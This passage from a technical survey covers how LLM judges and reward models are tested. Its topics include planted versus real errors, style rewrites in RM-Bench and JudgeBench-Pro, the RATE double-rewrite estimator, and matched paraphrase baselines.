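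A stronger control would have the same editor change the same part of the response by about as much while keeping it correct. In the ibuprofen example, the editor could reword the warning while keeping it equally accurate. Suppose a judge flags 10% of the originals, 25% of the harmlessly edited responses and 60% of the faulty ones. The editing would account for 15 points of the 50-point difference between faulty responses and originals, and the error for the other 35. For a judge that compares two responses, the tester can pair the faulty version with the harmlessly edited one, so that both contain an edit.

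Another check is to train a classifier to recognise edited responses. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this with code and found that small models struggled to tell edited code from unedited code. Larger models did better, but they may have been detecting the bugs rather than traces of editing.

### Planted errors compared with real ones

Studies differ on whether planted or real errors are easier to catch. In two studies from 2026, planted errors were easier. Mohammadi had a small model handle 60 customer support cases. Thirteen failed rule-based checks, and in all 13 the model had stopped too early. The same model, acting as a judge and told to check each step, flagged 6 of those 13 cases but 44 of 50 planted early stops.

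In the seven cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that sounded as if the problem was solved. Mohammadi's planting program never produces that pattern. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Using the same model as agent and judge may have contributed, since a model could overlook the same errors when judging that it makes as an agent.

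Teo and colleagues found a similar gap with systems that write reviews of scientific papers. Their own system caught more than 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. But when they tried it on papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of real errors, its reviews raised a concern similar to the stated reason in only 26% of cases.

All four systems tested did worse on the real errors than on the planted ones. But the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the systems were built for machine learning papers. Some authors also gave reasons for withdrawing that were too vague to match with confidence. The 26% may therefore understate what the system can find, and the gap can't be attributed to planting alone.

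The older comparison by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI suggests the opposite. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The programmers could consult a critic, a model trained to find errors, and were asked to make bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than bugs ChatGPT had made itself, and rated them more severe.

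However, ChatGPT's own bugs were all ones that somebody had already caught, while the programmers were trying to make theirs hard to find. In Teo and colleagues' study, by contrast, the real errors were ones the authors had missed until after they posted their papers. Whether planted errors look easy or hard therefore depends partly on how the researchers collected the real ones.

Planted errors can also be unrepresentative of real ones as a group, even when individual errors look real. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares faulty programs written by language models with faulty programs written by students. Raters took 83.7% of the model-written programs for human work and found their errors more plausible than the students', at 4.27 against 3.78 on average. The models mostly produced bugs with a single cause, such as a wrong condition,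 while more than a quarter of the students' programs had errors that fitted none of the named categories.

In a narrow enough task, planted errors can closely match real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 multiplication errors that a model had made and generated 10,000 planted candidates for each. Nearly all the real errors appeared among the candidates. With 10,000 attempts, even an error with a probability of 1 in 2,000 would almost certainly appear, but the planting program also assigned a high probability to many of the real errors. Training on planted errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves.

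The mismatch affects both training and the choice of thresholds. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on inserted bugs, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rarer among those bugs. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds they had set on planted errors carried over to 261 notes from commercial products. After recalibration, their fact-checking prompt still detected more errors than the best of the eight original setups, with half as many false alarms. They could use planted errors to find a better method, but not to set its threshold for real notes.

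### How much depends on who plants the error

Li and colleagues tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new wrong answers for 200 JUDGEREVA items, 50 of each kind. The questions, correct answers and instructions stayed the same. GPT-4o rated the new errors about as subtle as the old ones, with an average of 3.88 against 3.82. Yet every judge did worse on all four kinds:

| Planted error | Fall in accuracy across the seven judges | Rank correlation between the two versions |
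|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 22–40 points | 1.00 |
| Reversal | 3–24 points | 0.91 |
| Overclaim | 5–26 points | 0.84 |
| Omission | 5–16 points | 0.25 |

The subtlety rating is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Even within the original set, its correlation with how often judges succeeded had a magnitude of only about 0.1. A score of 80% on planted fabrications means little unless we know which model planted them. The judges' ranking was much more stable than their scores, except on omissions, where the scores on Claude's version were too close together to rank the judges reliably.

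Claude's style may also have contributed to the lower scores. GPT-4o had written many of the correct answers, so pairing them with wrong answers by Claude creates cross-model pairs. Judges that favor Claude's style would do worse on these pairs even if its errors were no harder to find. If the 200 items were typical of the full set, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on fabrications would have fallen from 67% to about 30%. That is well below guessing, so something about Claude's wrong answers must have made the judge prefer them, perhaps the style or the invented details themselves.

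A tester could separate these explanations by having Claude write a set of correct answers too, then having each model plant errors in both sets. If judges still did worse on Claude's errors whichever model wrote the original, style would be a less likely explanation. A program could also limit how many words each model changes, which would leave less room for its style to show.

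## Rewrites that change style and keep correctness

A style rewrite changes a response's presentation but not its correctness, roughly the reverse of planting an error. The tester takes a right and a wrong response, has a language model change the length, tone or formatting of one or both, and checks whether the judge still picks the right one. If the rewrite left both answers unchanged, any change in the verdict comes from the presentation or from the judge's inconsistency between runs.

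### How RM-Bench builds its pairs

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to reward models. GPT-4o wrote all the right responses and most of the wrong ones.

| Domain | Pairs | Source of the wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | GPT-4o plants a factual error in its own right response |
| Mathematics | 529 | Another GPT-4o sample for the same problem |
| Code | 228 | Another GPT-4o sample for the same task |
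| Safety, harmless requests that sound alarming | 157 | GPT-4o refuses, following instructions to be overcautious |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | A different model, which rarely refuses, complies |

Reference answers and unit tests supply the labels for mathematics and code. For chat, people checked that the right response was accurate and that the wrong one contained the planted error. Of 519 prompts, 183 passed. The paper's summary table gives 129, but the published chat scores are consistent only with 183. The pairs for harmful requests are cross-model pairs and make up about a fifth of the total.

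GPT-4o then rewrote every response. Its originals were long and used Markdown, the markup behind headings, bullet points and bold text. GPT-4o removed the formatting to produce a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to produce a short one. Each question now has three right and three wrong responses, which make nine pairs:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
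|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In easy pairs the right response has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Accuracy at each level is the average over three cells. A reward model scores each response separately, so six scores are enough for all nine comparisons.

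### The 2024 scores

Of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. A model that responded only to correctness would get the same score on all three, while one that always preferred the more elaborate response would get 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

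A score below 50% on hard pairs means that the model gave the wrong response the higher reward more often than not. Guessing would produce a similar score, but it doesn't explain this one, because the model was right 74.7% of the time when the same answers appeared in matching styles. Giving the wrong answer the more elaborate style lowered its accuracy by 28 points.

The Skywork model still responded to correctness on the hard pairs. A model that ignored correctness and picked the more elaborate response in a share f of pairs would score f on easy pairs and 1 − f on hard ones, so its two scores would add up to 100%. The Skywork model's scores add up to 135.6%. Its two scores also imply that, when the styles differed, it picked the right response 67.8% of the time and the more elaborate response 71.2% of the time.

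Results differ greatly between domains, which the overall figures don't show. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and cover only pairs whose styles differ.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Picked the right response | Picked the more elaborate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 79.6% |
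| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% | 53.3% | 72.6% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 96.1% | 93.4% | 95.5% | 52.1% |

Without the safety pairs, hard accuracy would be 31%. In a safety pair, one response refuses and the other complies, which is a far bigger difference than one wrong fact or a bug. On code, the model could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code even when the styles matched, so style decided most of its choices.

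A preference for plain responses raises accuracy on hard pairs, so that score can mislead when read alone. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had one of the highest scores on hard pairs, 69.4%, but only 57.5% on easy ones. A model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena had learned a strong preference for elaborate responses and almost nothing about correctness. It scored 87.0% on easy pairs, 54.2% on normal pairs and 15.5% on hard ones.

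### One word against one clause

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The right answer says the cat illustrates quantum superposition and gets a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the reward by only 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its reward from 4.47 to 4.66.

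Pairwise accuracy counts the first comparison as a success, although the gap is only 0.01 and the extra clause adds 0.19. The clause is true, so the higher reward may partly reflect its content. The example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the cat's state is entangled with the atom's in the thought experiment.

Some reward models score correctness and verbosity separately, which should help distinguish correctness from style. Liu and colleagues tested one of them, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and found that its correctness score clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily.

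### Did the rewrites preserve the labels?

The short chat responses average 40 tokens, about a tenth as long as the detailed ones. A summary that drops so much could easily drop the planted mistake. Liu and colleagues describe checking the chat pairs before the rewriting but don't mention checking them again afterwards.

In the printed examples, the wrong answers are still wrong after rewriting. All three versions of the wrong answer about the cat mention "entanglement". In a programming example, the short version drops a false claim about how Python rounds numbers but keeps the faulty code.

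If a summary dropped the mistake from a wrong response, it would distort the easy and normal scores, because only those pairs use short wrong responses. Hard pairs always use one of the two longer versions of the wrong response, so dropped mistakes can't explain the low hard scores. Hard pairs can still be flawed if a summary introduces an error into the right response or leaves out something the answer needs.

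Removing the Markdown also removed content that should have stayed. The mathematics responses shrank from 720 tokens to about 500, and the correct safety responses from 385 to 172. In the example about the cat, the plain version of the correct answer omits the sealed box, the Geiger counter and the poison, which the Markdown version describes. Comparing the two versions therefore mixes the effect of formatting with the effects of length and content. Testers can estimate such side effects by rewriting the responses a second time.

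Matching the style of two responses doesn't fully match their length either. In chat, the detailed wrong responses are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, with or without Markdown.

Even if every rewrite kept its answer intact, the label could still be disputed. Land and Bikel inspected the items their method had flagged as suspect and found that RM-Bench's style variants were a frequent source. Often the right response was so brief that a detailed response with a small flaw was arguably better. Land and Bikel also found an easy chat pair in which the response labelled right was plainly wrong. A judge told to choose the more helpful response could reasonably pick a detailed response with a small flaw over a brief correct one, so the judge's instructions should say that correctness comes first.

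A tester can check rewritten code by rerunning the unit tests, and rewritten mathematics by comparing the final answers. For chat, somebody has to read the rewritten responses and confirm that the mistake is still there and that no new one has appeared.

### Scores since 2024

Reward models now do much better on RM-Bench. The first row shows the 2024 model for comparison. The two Qwen3 models come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists the scores for the Llama model from the same series.

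| Reward model | Average | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (2024), Llama 3.1, 8B | 70.1% | 46.6% | 74.7% | 89.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6B | 74.4% | 54.8% | 78.0% | 90.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8B | 82.6% | 70.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | 92.8% | 86.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

The last model is the same size as the 2024 model, and its accuracy on hard pairs is 40 points higher. In a September 2026 comparison, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports even higher top scores of 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal pairs and 93.5% on hard pairs.

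Prompted judges can reach similar averages. *Skill-RM* reports 91.5% for a method using Qwen3.5-27B, but 84.2% for the same method using a much larger Qwen3.5 model. Many small judges trained to write out their reasoning score much lower. The best one averaged 75.7% in a November 2026 comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*.

Some of the progress may be specific to the benchmark. The Llama model in the last row is the one that agreed unusually often with labels that Land and Bikel had flagged. Its developers drew its training data from a pool of 40 million preference pairs, many of them public, which may overlap with the test or closely resemble it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges and reward models for twelve kinds of bias and found this model still highly susceptible to several. Resistance to length and Markdown evidently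 doesn't protect a model from other cues. Liu and colleagues had already noticed a reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, a bias that RM-Bench doesn't cover.

Small differences between papers mean little, because the same model can get different scores. Liu and colleagues measured 50.7% on hard pairs for InternLM2-20B-Reward, while *Open Rubric System* lists 62.8%.

### Removing the bias by reweighting the training data

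Reward models learn to prefer elaborate responses partly from their training data. Wang and colleagues note that the longer response is preferred 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. They tried to remove the bias without collecting new data.

They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's loss on easy, normal and hard pairs. They used these estimates to compute weights intended to make the model worse on easy pairs and better on hard ones, and then trained a new model with them. Another version set separate targets for each domain, fifteen in all. The last two columns are again calculations for pairs whose styles differ.

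| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Picked the right response | Picked the more elaborate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 65.0% | 72.6% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 65.1% | 58.5% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 67.3% | 64.7% |

With three targets, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The new model relied much less on style but was no better at picking the right response. A developer who looked only at hard accuracy would mistake this for a large overall gain.

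RM-Bench supplied the targets, so improvement on it is weak evidence that the method works more generally. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate check, fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 points with fifteen. The three-target version also did badly on harmless requests that sound alarming. Wang and colleagues traced most of that problem to a small class of training pairs.

### Restyling responses for AI judges

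AI judges can be sensitive to style too. For *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li and colleagues made two extra versions of every pair in JUDGEREVA, their test with planted errors. In one, GPT-4o polished both responses, keeping each within 20% of its original length. In the other, it padded only the wrong response. A judge got credit only if it judged both the original pair and the rewritten one correctly.

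On the 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% with either rewrite. Llama 3.3 70B scored 73.9% with polishing but only 32.2% with padding. Llama must have been right on at least 73.9% of the plain pairs, so padding turned a correct verdict into a wrong one on at least 41.7% of the items. Polishing both responses gives neither an obvious advantage, which may be why it caused fewer errors.

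Li and colleagues checked the lengths of these rewrites automatically, but a length check can't show whether the padding introduced a new mistake or softened the planted one. When they restyled JudgeBench pairs, they again used GPT-4o, the model that had written those pairs, to avoid bringing in another model's style.

### Fixed answers in the judge's own style

A tester can also start from answers whose correctness is already known and change only the wording around them. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions. They had the judge model answer each question in its own words, then told GPT-4.1 to write two responses in that style, one with the right option and one with a wrong option, keeping everything else identical.

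They used the results to measure perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model, and wanted to keep an unfamiliar style from inflating it. The same procedure could produce pairs for testing a judge, since both responses would have the same style and nearly the same length.

Their published example shows how it can go wrong. The question asks what it means for an action to be intrinsically permissible. The right response says that the action is permissible apart from its effects, "regardless of its consequences". The wrong one says that it is permissible only because of its effects, but also ends "regardless of its consequences". That phrase, which came from the judge model's own answer, fits the right option but contradicts the wrong one, so a judge could reject the wrong response as incoherent without knowing any philosophy.

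GPT-4.1 had instructions to remove any wording that revealed the answer. Zhou and colleagues say checking the responses by hand would have been too much work. A partial check that takes little work is to insert each option into the shared wording and ask a model, without showing it the question, which version contradicts itself.

### JudgeBench-Pro

RM-Bench varies length and formatting, while *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for features that mislead judges. The model rewrote wrong responses to make them more appealing, and a judge compared them with the right ones and explained its choices. The model then used the explanations behind the judge's mistakes to propose further features, such as an air of novelty. The researchers kept a feature if adding it to wrong responses raised the judge's error rate on JudgeBench.

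They used ten of these features to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench. They rewrote the wrong response in each of the 620 original pairs ten times, once per feature, which gave 6,200 new pairs. They kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly in both orders. Human reviewers then removed 163 whose two answers agreed, leaving 1,178.

Li and colleagues ran seven judges on both tests. The middle column below is calculated from the drops they report. The last column averages the drops on three measures: accuracy on knowledge pairs, accuracy on reasoning pairs, and the share of all pairs judged correctly in both orders.

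| Judge | Right in both orders, JudgeBench | Right in both orders, JudgeBench-Pro | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% | 10.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% | 15.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% | 30.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% | 47.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% | 39.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 8.4% | 24.7 points |
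| GPT-4o mini | 35.7% | 7.5% | 28.6 points |

The two Claude models are less than two points apart on JudgeBench but about 19 points apart on JudgeBench-Pro, so JudgeBench is a poor guide to how badly the smaller model does on JudgeBench-Pro. The ranking by both-orders score is otherwise the same on both tests.

The misleading features explain only part of the drop. Lai and colleagues kept only pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged, and it may have misjudged some of them before the rewrite too. Li and colleagues' JudgeBench scores cover only GPT-4o's pairs, while JudgeBench-Pro also draws on the pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were harder for most judges.

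Before any such filtering, the effect was much smaller. Lai and colleagues measured it on seven small models, using the features found for each, and error rates on JudgeBench rose by 4.5 to 10.8 points. Those models were already weak judges, so they had less accuracy to lose. Scoring the stronger judges on the original versions of the 1,178 pairs that remained after filtering would give a better estimate for them.

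Lai and colleagues checked whether rewriting had turned wrong answers into right ones. They used another model to compare the two answers in each pair, and it marked them as equal in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of a sample of rewritten pairs. That increase of about two points is too small to explain the higher error rates. But among the pairs that Qwen3-32B got wrong, human reviewers found matching answers in 12%. Selecting pairs that the judge got wrong had also selected for bad labels, so the human review was necessary.

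Lai and colleagues' check on whether length caused the errors is less convincing. On RewardBench, adding misleading features made the wrong responses about a third longer and raised a Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. Cutting the responses back to roughly their original length lowered the error rate to 27.9%. For a Mistral model, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause, because the error rates stayed slightly above the originals. But cutting removed more than 85% of the increase for both models. The extra length may have caused most of that increase, or the cuts may have lowered the error rate by removing the misleading text or leaving the responses visibly unfinished.

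Length matters less in JudgeBench-Pro, where the rewritten responses are only 8.4% longer on average. To separate length from the other features, a tester could add the same amount of neutral text to the wrong responses and compare the error rates.

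## Correcting for the rewriter's unintended changes

A language model told to change one attribute of a response usually changes others as well. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. When the response was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. If a reward model scores the rewrite higher than the original, the tester can't tell whether the attribute or the other changes raised the score.

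One way to correct for the rewriter's unintended changes is to rewrite every response twice, a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). It works well for changes that happen in both directions, such as corrected typos, but there are good reasons to doubt that it works as well for changes in correctness.

### Three ways to estimate an effect

Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to question x. The average treatment effect of an attribute is

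ATE = E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

where Y(1) and Y(0) are, as before, the same response with and without the attribute, and E is the average over questions and responses.

Reber and colleagues also define this effect separately for two groups of responses. The ATT (average treatment effect on the treated) covers responses that have the attribute, and the ATU (average treatment effect on the untreated) covers those that lack it. If the attribute is correctness, the ATT is how much reward the correct responses would lose on average if they were wrong, and the ATU is how much the wrong ones would gain on average if they were correct. The two can differ, and the ATE is their average, weighted by the size of each group.

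They compare three estimators:

- The raw difference is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of those without it. It includes the effect of every confound.
- The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with a rewrite that switches the attribute. This removes differences between responses but adds the rewriter's unintended changes.
- RATE compares the first rewrite with a second one that switches the attribute back. The rewriter has now worked on both texts, so its usual corrections should appear in both.

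One of their examples is a film review full of typos. The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

The original's reward is two points lower than the first rewrite's, −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, because the original had typos that GPT-4o corrected without being asked. Comparing the two therefore mixes the effect of the typos with the effect of starting with a vowel. Comparing the second rewrite with the first, neither of which has the typos, gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 for the vowel alone.

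### Tests with a known answer

To see whether this holds on average, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. As they misspelt more of the words, both the raw difference and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, where the true effect should be.

A second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a review is. That score should hardly depend on length. About 9,000 reviews were resampled to link length with sentiment, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. As the link strengthened, the raw difference changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and RATE hardly moved. A second rewrite made much less difference here than it did with the typos.

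The same resampling can test RATE on an attribute whose true effect is unknown. If the estimate changes as a correlation in the data gets stronger, the unintended changes aren't cancelling out. A stable estimate is weaker evidence that they are, because an unintended change that always accompanies one direction of the rewrite could shift the estimate by the same amount in every sample.

### How much length bias remains

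Reber and colleagues applied RATE to popular reward models and found that the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the raw differences, while the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing raw averages.

They print eight randomly chosen answers with their rewards, which show how this can happen. One is an untidy answer about video games, partly in lower case. GPT-4o lengthened and tidied it, and the reward rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o then shortened this version, the reward fell only to 0.147. Across all eight answers, the longer version's reward is on average 0.019 higher than the shorter one's if one of the two is the original, but only 0.002 higher if both are rewrites. These averages are calculated from the printed rewards, and eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

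Two other studies used double rewrites and still found a preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three AI judges, with 100 questions for each of five attributes. The models preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with more list formatting in 89.5%. Three people also judged each pair, and the models disagreed with the majority of them 39.4% of the time, averaged over all five attributes. For lists, the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time, because people liked the lists too.

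In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a stronger preference. They lengthened responses and then shortened them again, keeping the content the same as far as possible. An ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model gave the shorter version the higher reward only 24.6% of the time. A model they had trained to attend more to the question did so 48.0% of the time, so it had almost no preference.

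These results don't necessarily contradict those of Reber and colleagues, who report the average gap in reward relative to how much rewards vary between responses. A small gap can still decide most comparisons between two versions of the same text. Suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 across responses, that the longer version of a response gets 0.1 more on average, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 across pairs. The average gap is only a tenth of the standard deviation across responses, but the longer version wins about 75% of the time. The average gap matters when the responses differ a lot in quality, and the win rate when they are nearly equal.

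### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions.

The first is that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. If ξ stands for everything the rewriter may change by accident, such as grammar and tone, then ξ must have the same distribution whether the rewrite adds the attribute or removes it.

The second is that side effects add to the reward without interacting with the attribute:

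R = (reward for the attribute and the unchanged content) + (reward for ξ)

RATE subtracts the reward of one rewrite from that of the other. The average reward for ξ is the same in both, so it cancels, leaving the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues stress that the conditions for this proof are sufficient but not necessary, and that the proof only shows the method can work.

The first assumption also requires that the effect of the unintended changes not depend on the state of the starting text. Suppose each typo lowers the score by 0.25 points and the rewriter corrects half of the typos each time. A review with eight typos has four after the first rewrite and two after the second. For an attribute with no effect of its own, the single-rewrite estimate is wrong by 1.0, and RATE is still wrong by 0.5 in the opposite direction. RATE removes the whole error in the published example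 because GPT-4o corrected every typo in the first rewrite.

Some side effects also depend on the direction of the rewrite. In one printed example, GPT-4o had to make an answer about a criminal justice degree more negative, and it changed what the degree "is able to" provide into what it is "unable to" provide. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The apparent effect of sentiment is about 0.07 with either one rewrite or two, but the negative version also makes a different factual claim. A second rewrite can't separate the effect of sentiment from that of the claim, because both change back together.

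If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the effect in tidied text. A reward model might respond strongly to sentiment in clean prose and barely at all in reviews full of typos. Comparing two rewrites would then show the strong response, even if most of the original reviews were full of typos.

### Applying the assumptions to correctness

Reber and colleagues list correctness among the attributes worth measuring, but they test RATE on other attributes. The following argument is reasoning, not a published finding.

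A rewriter can break a sound proof by reversing one inequality and leaving the rest unchanged. Repairing a broken proof requires finding the error, and the rewriter may then have to add a missing case or replace the whole argument. Repairs are therefore likely to change the length, method and amount of explanation more than breaks do, which makes the first assumption doubtful.

Suppose correctness is worth 1.0 points of reward, breaking a response has no side effects, and repairing one adds explanation worth 0.4 points.

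| Starting response | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 (original against broken) | 1.4 (repaired against broken) |
| Wrong | 1.4 (repaired against original) | 1.0 (repaired against broken again) |

The second rewrite adds an error to the estimate if the starting response is right. If the starting response is wrong, the second rewrite removes an error, because making the corrected response wrong again leaves the extra explanation in place. The tester should therefore report the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) and on the untreated (ATU) separately. A large gap between them suggests such an error, although the true effects could also differ.

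The problem is smaller if the rewriter can repair its planted error by reversing the edit. Errors that a model makes by itself are often harder to undo. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) offers indirect evidence from programming, using models that revise programs by replacing individual tokens. When these models revised programs that they had got wrong themselves, at most 0.3% passed the tests afterwards. The study's planted errors were a few wrong tokens in otherwise correct programs, but most of the models' own faulty programs had more wrong with them than that.

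Repairs can also fail. If 30% of the repaired responses are still wrong, a true effect of 1.0 will be measured as 0.7, assuming the repairs have no side effects. An answer checker can find the failures, but discarding them leaves only the responses that were easy to repair.

The second assumption is also doubtful. More explanation may raise the reward of a right answer but lower that of a wrong one, because it makes the mistake easier to see. One way to check is with RM-Bench's style matrix. If the assumption holds, the reward gap between right and wrong answers should be the same in every style.

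### Rewrite quality in each direction

Reber and colleagues judged the quality of their rewrites by reading them, since there is no perfect rewrite to compare them with. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) graded rewrites separately for adding a behaviour and for removing it.

One study trains a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one response to another, for example because the preferred response answers the question directly before giving context. To test an explanation, GPT-5-mini adds the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

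Two AI judges graded the rewrites for a sample of 50 response pairs on a scale of 1 to 10. A high grade means the rewrite made the requested change with a minimal edit and kept the rest of the response.

| Rewriting method | Adding, graded by GPT-5-mini | Removing, graded by GPT-5-mini | Adding, graded by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, graded by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.44 | 8.43 |
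| Finding the relevant words first | 9.60 | 9.32 | 9.49 | 9.19 |
| Untargeted edit | 3.17 | 1.82 | 3.33 | 4.21 |

With a plain instruction, rewrites that removed a behaviour scored 1.0 to 1.4 points lower than rewrites that added one. The gap fell to about 0.3 points when a language model first found the words that express the behaviour. Even for simple behaviours, then, rewrite quality can depend on whether the behaviour is being added or removed. But the additions and removals started from different responses, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5-mini also graded its own rewrites, although GPT-4.1-mini's grades show the same pattern for the two targeted methods.

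The printed examples still contain unintended changes. In one, GPT-5-mini had to make the source of the information clear, and it changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems." The reward rose by 1.2 points, but the edit also corrected the singular to the plural. In another, GPT-5-mini had to ask which kind of wave the user meant, but it also deleted an irrelevant question about waves on the moon.

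For one reward model, 48.4% of the trained explainer's explanations passed in both directions, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's. These tests compare an original with a single rewrite, so the rewriter's unintended changes can affect the result. If an edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, regardless of what it changed, an explanation would pass both tests 25% of the time by chance. Measuring how often harmless edits pass would show how much of the 48.4% is due to the explanations.

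### Comparing targeted edits with harmless ones

Yang, Levy and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* (2026) that every study of this kind needs such a baseline. An edit always changes some wording along with the attribute, and language models react to changes in wording. A tester should therefore check whether a targeted edit changes a model's output more than a harmless edit of similar size does.

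One example uses 919 patient descriptions from a medical exam. Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

Larger edits change more answers. On one yes-or-no question about whether patients could manage at home, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes and have a language model write a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share. The paraphrasing model has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point.

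They measure the change in several ways. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of answers that change, but this misses any shift in probability that leaves the answer the same. If P and Q are the model's answer probabilities before and after an edit, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum of P(k) × log[P(k)/M(k)] over the possible answers k. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer doesn't flip, but the divergence is about 0.02.

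For each prompt, they then calculate

D = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, harmless edit)

and test whether the average of D is above zero. In simulations, this detected real effects far more often than comparing flip rates did.

Yang and colleagues used the method to recheck a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three decisions, five measures and two Llama models. Only five results were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for edits that made the language more colourful and all on the smaller model. No gender edit had a significant effect.

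Repeating the original prompt would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, the edit changed the output more than random sampling did, but it changed the output more than the paraphrases did in only 2 of those 14.

The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. In a set of professional biographies, changing the person's gender to female shifted Qwen3-32B's preference from "professor" towards "nurse" by about 0.5 in log-odds. This shift rarely changed the answer, and answers changed only 0.7 percentage points more often than with paraphrases.

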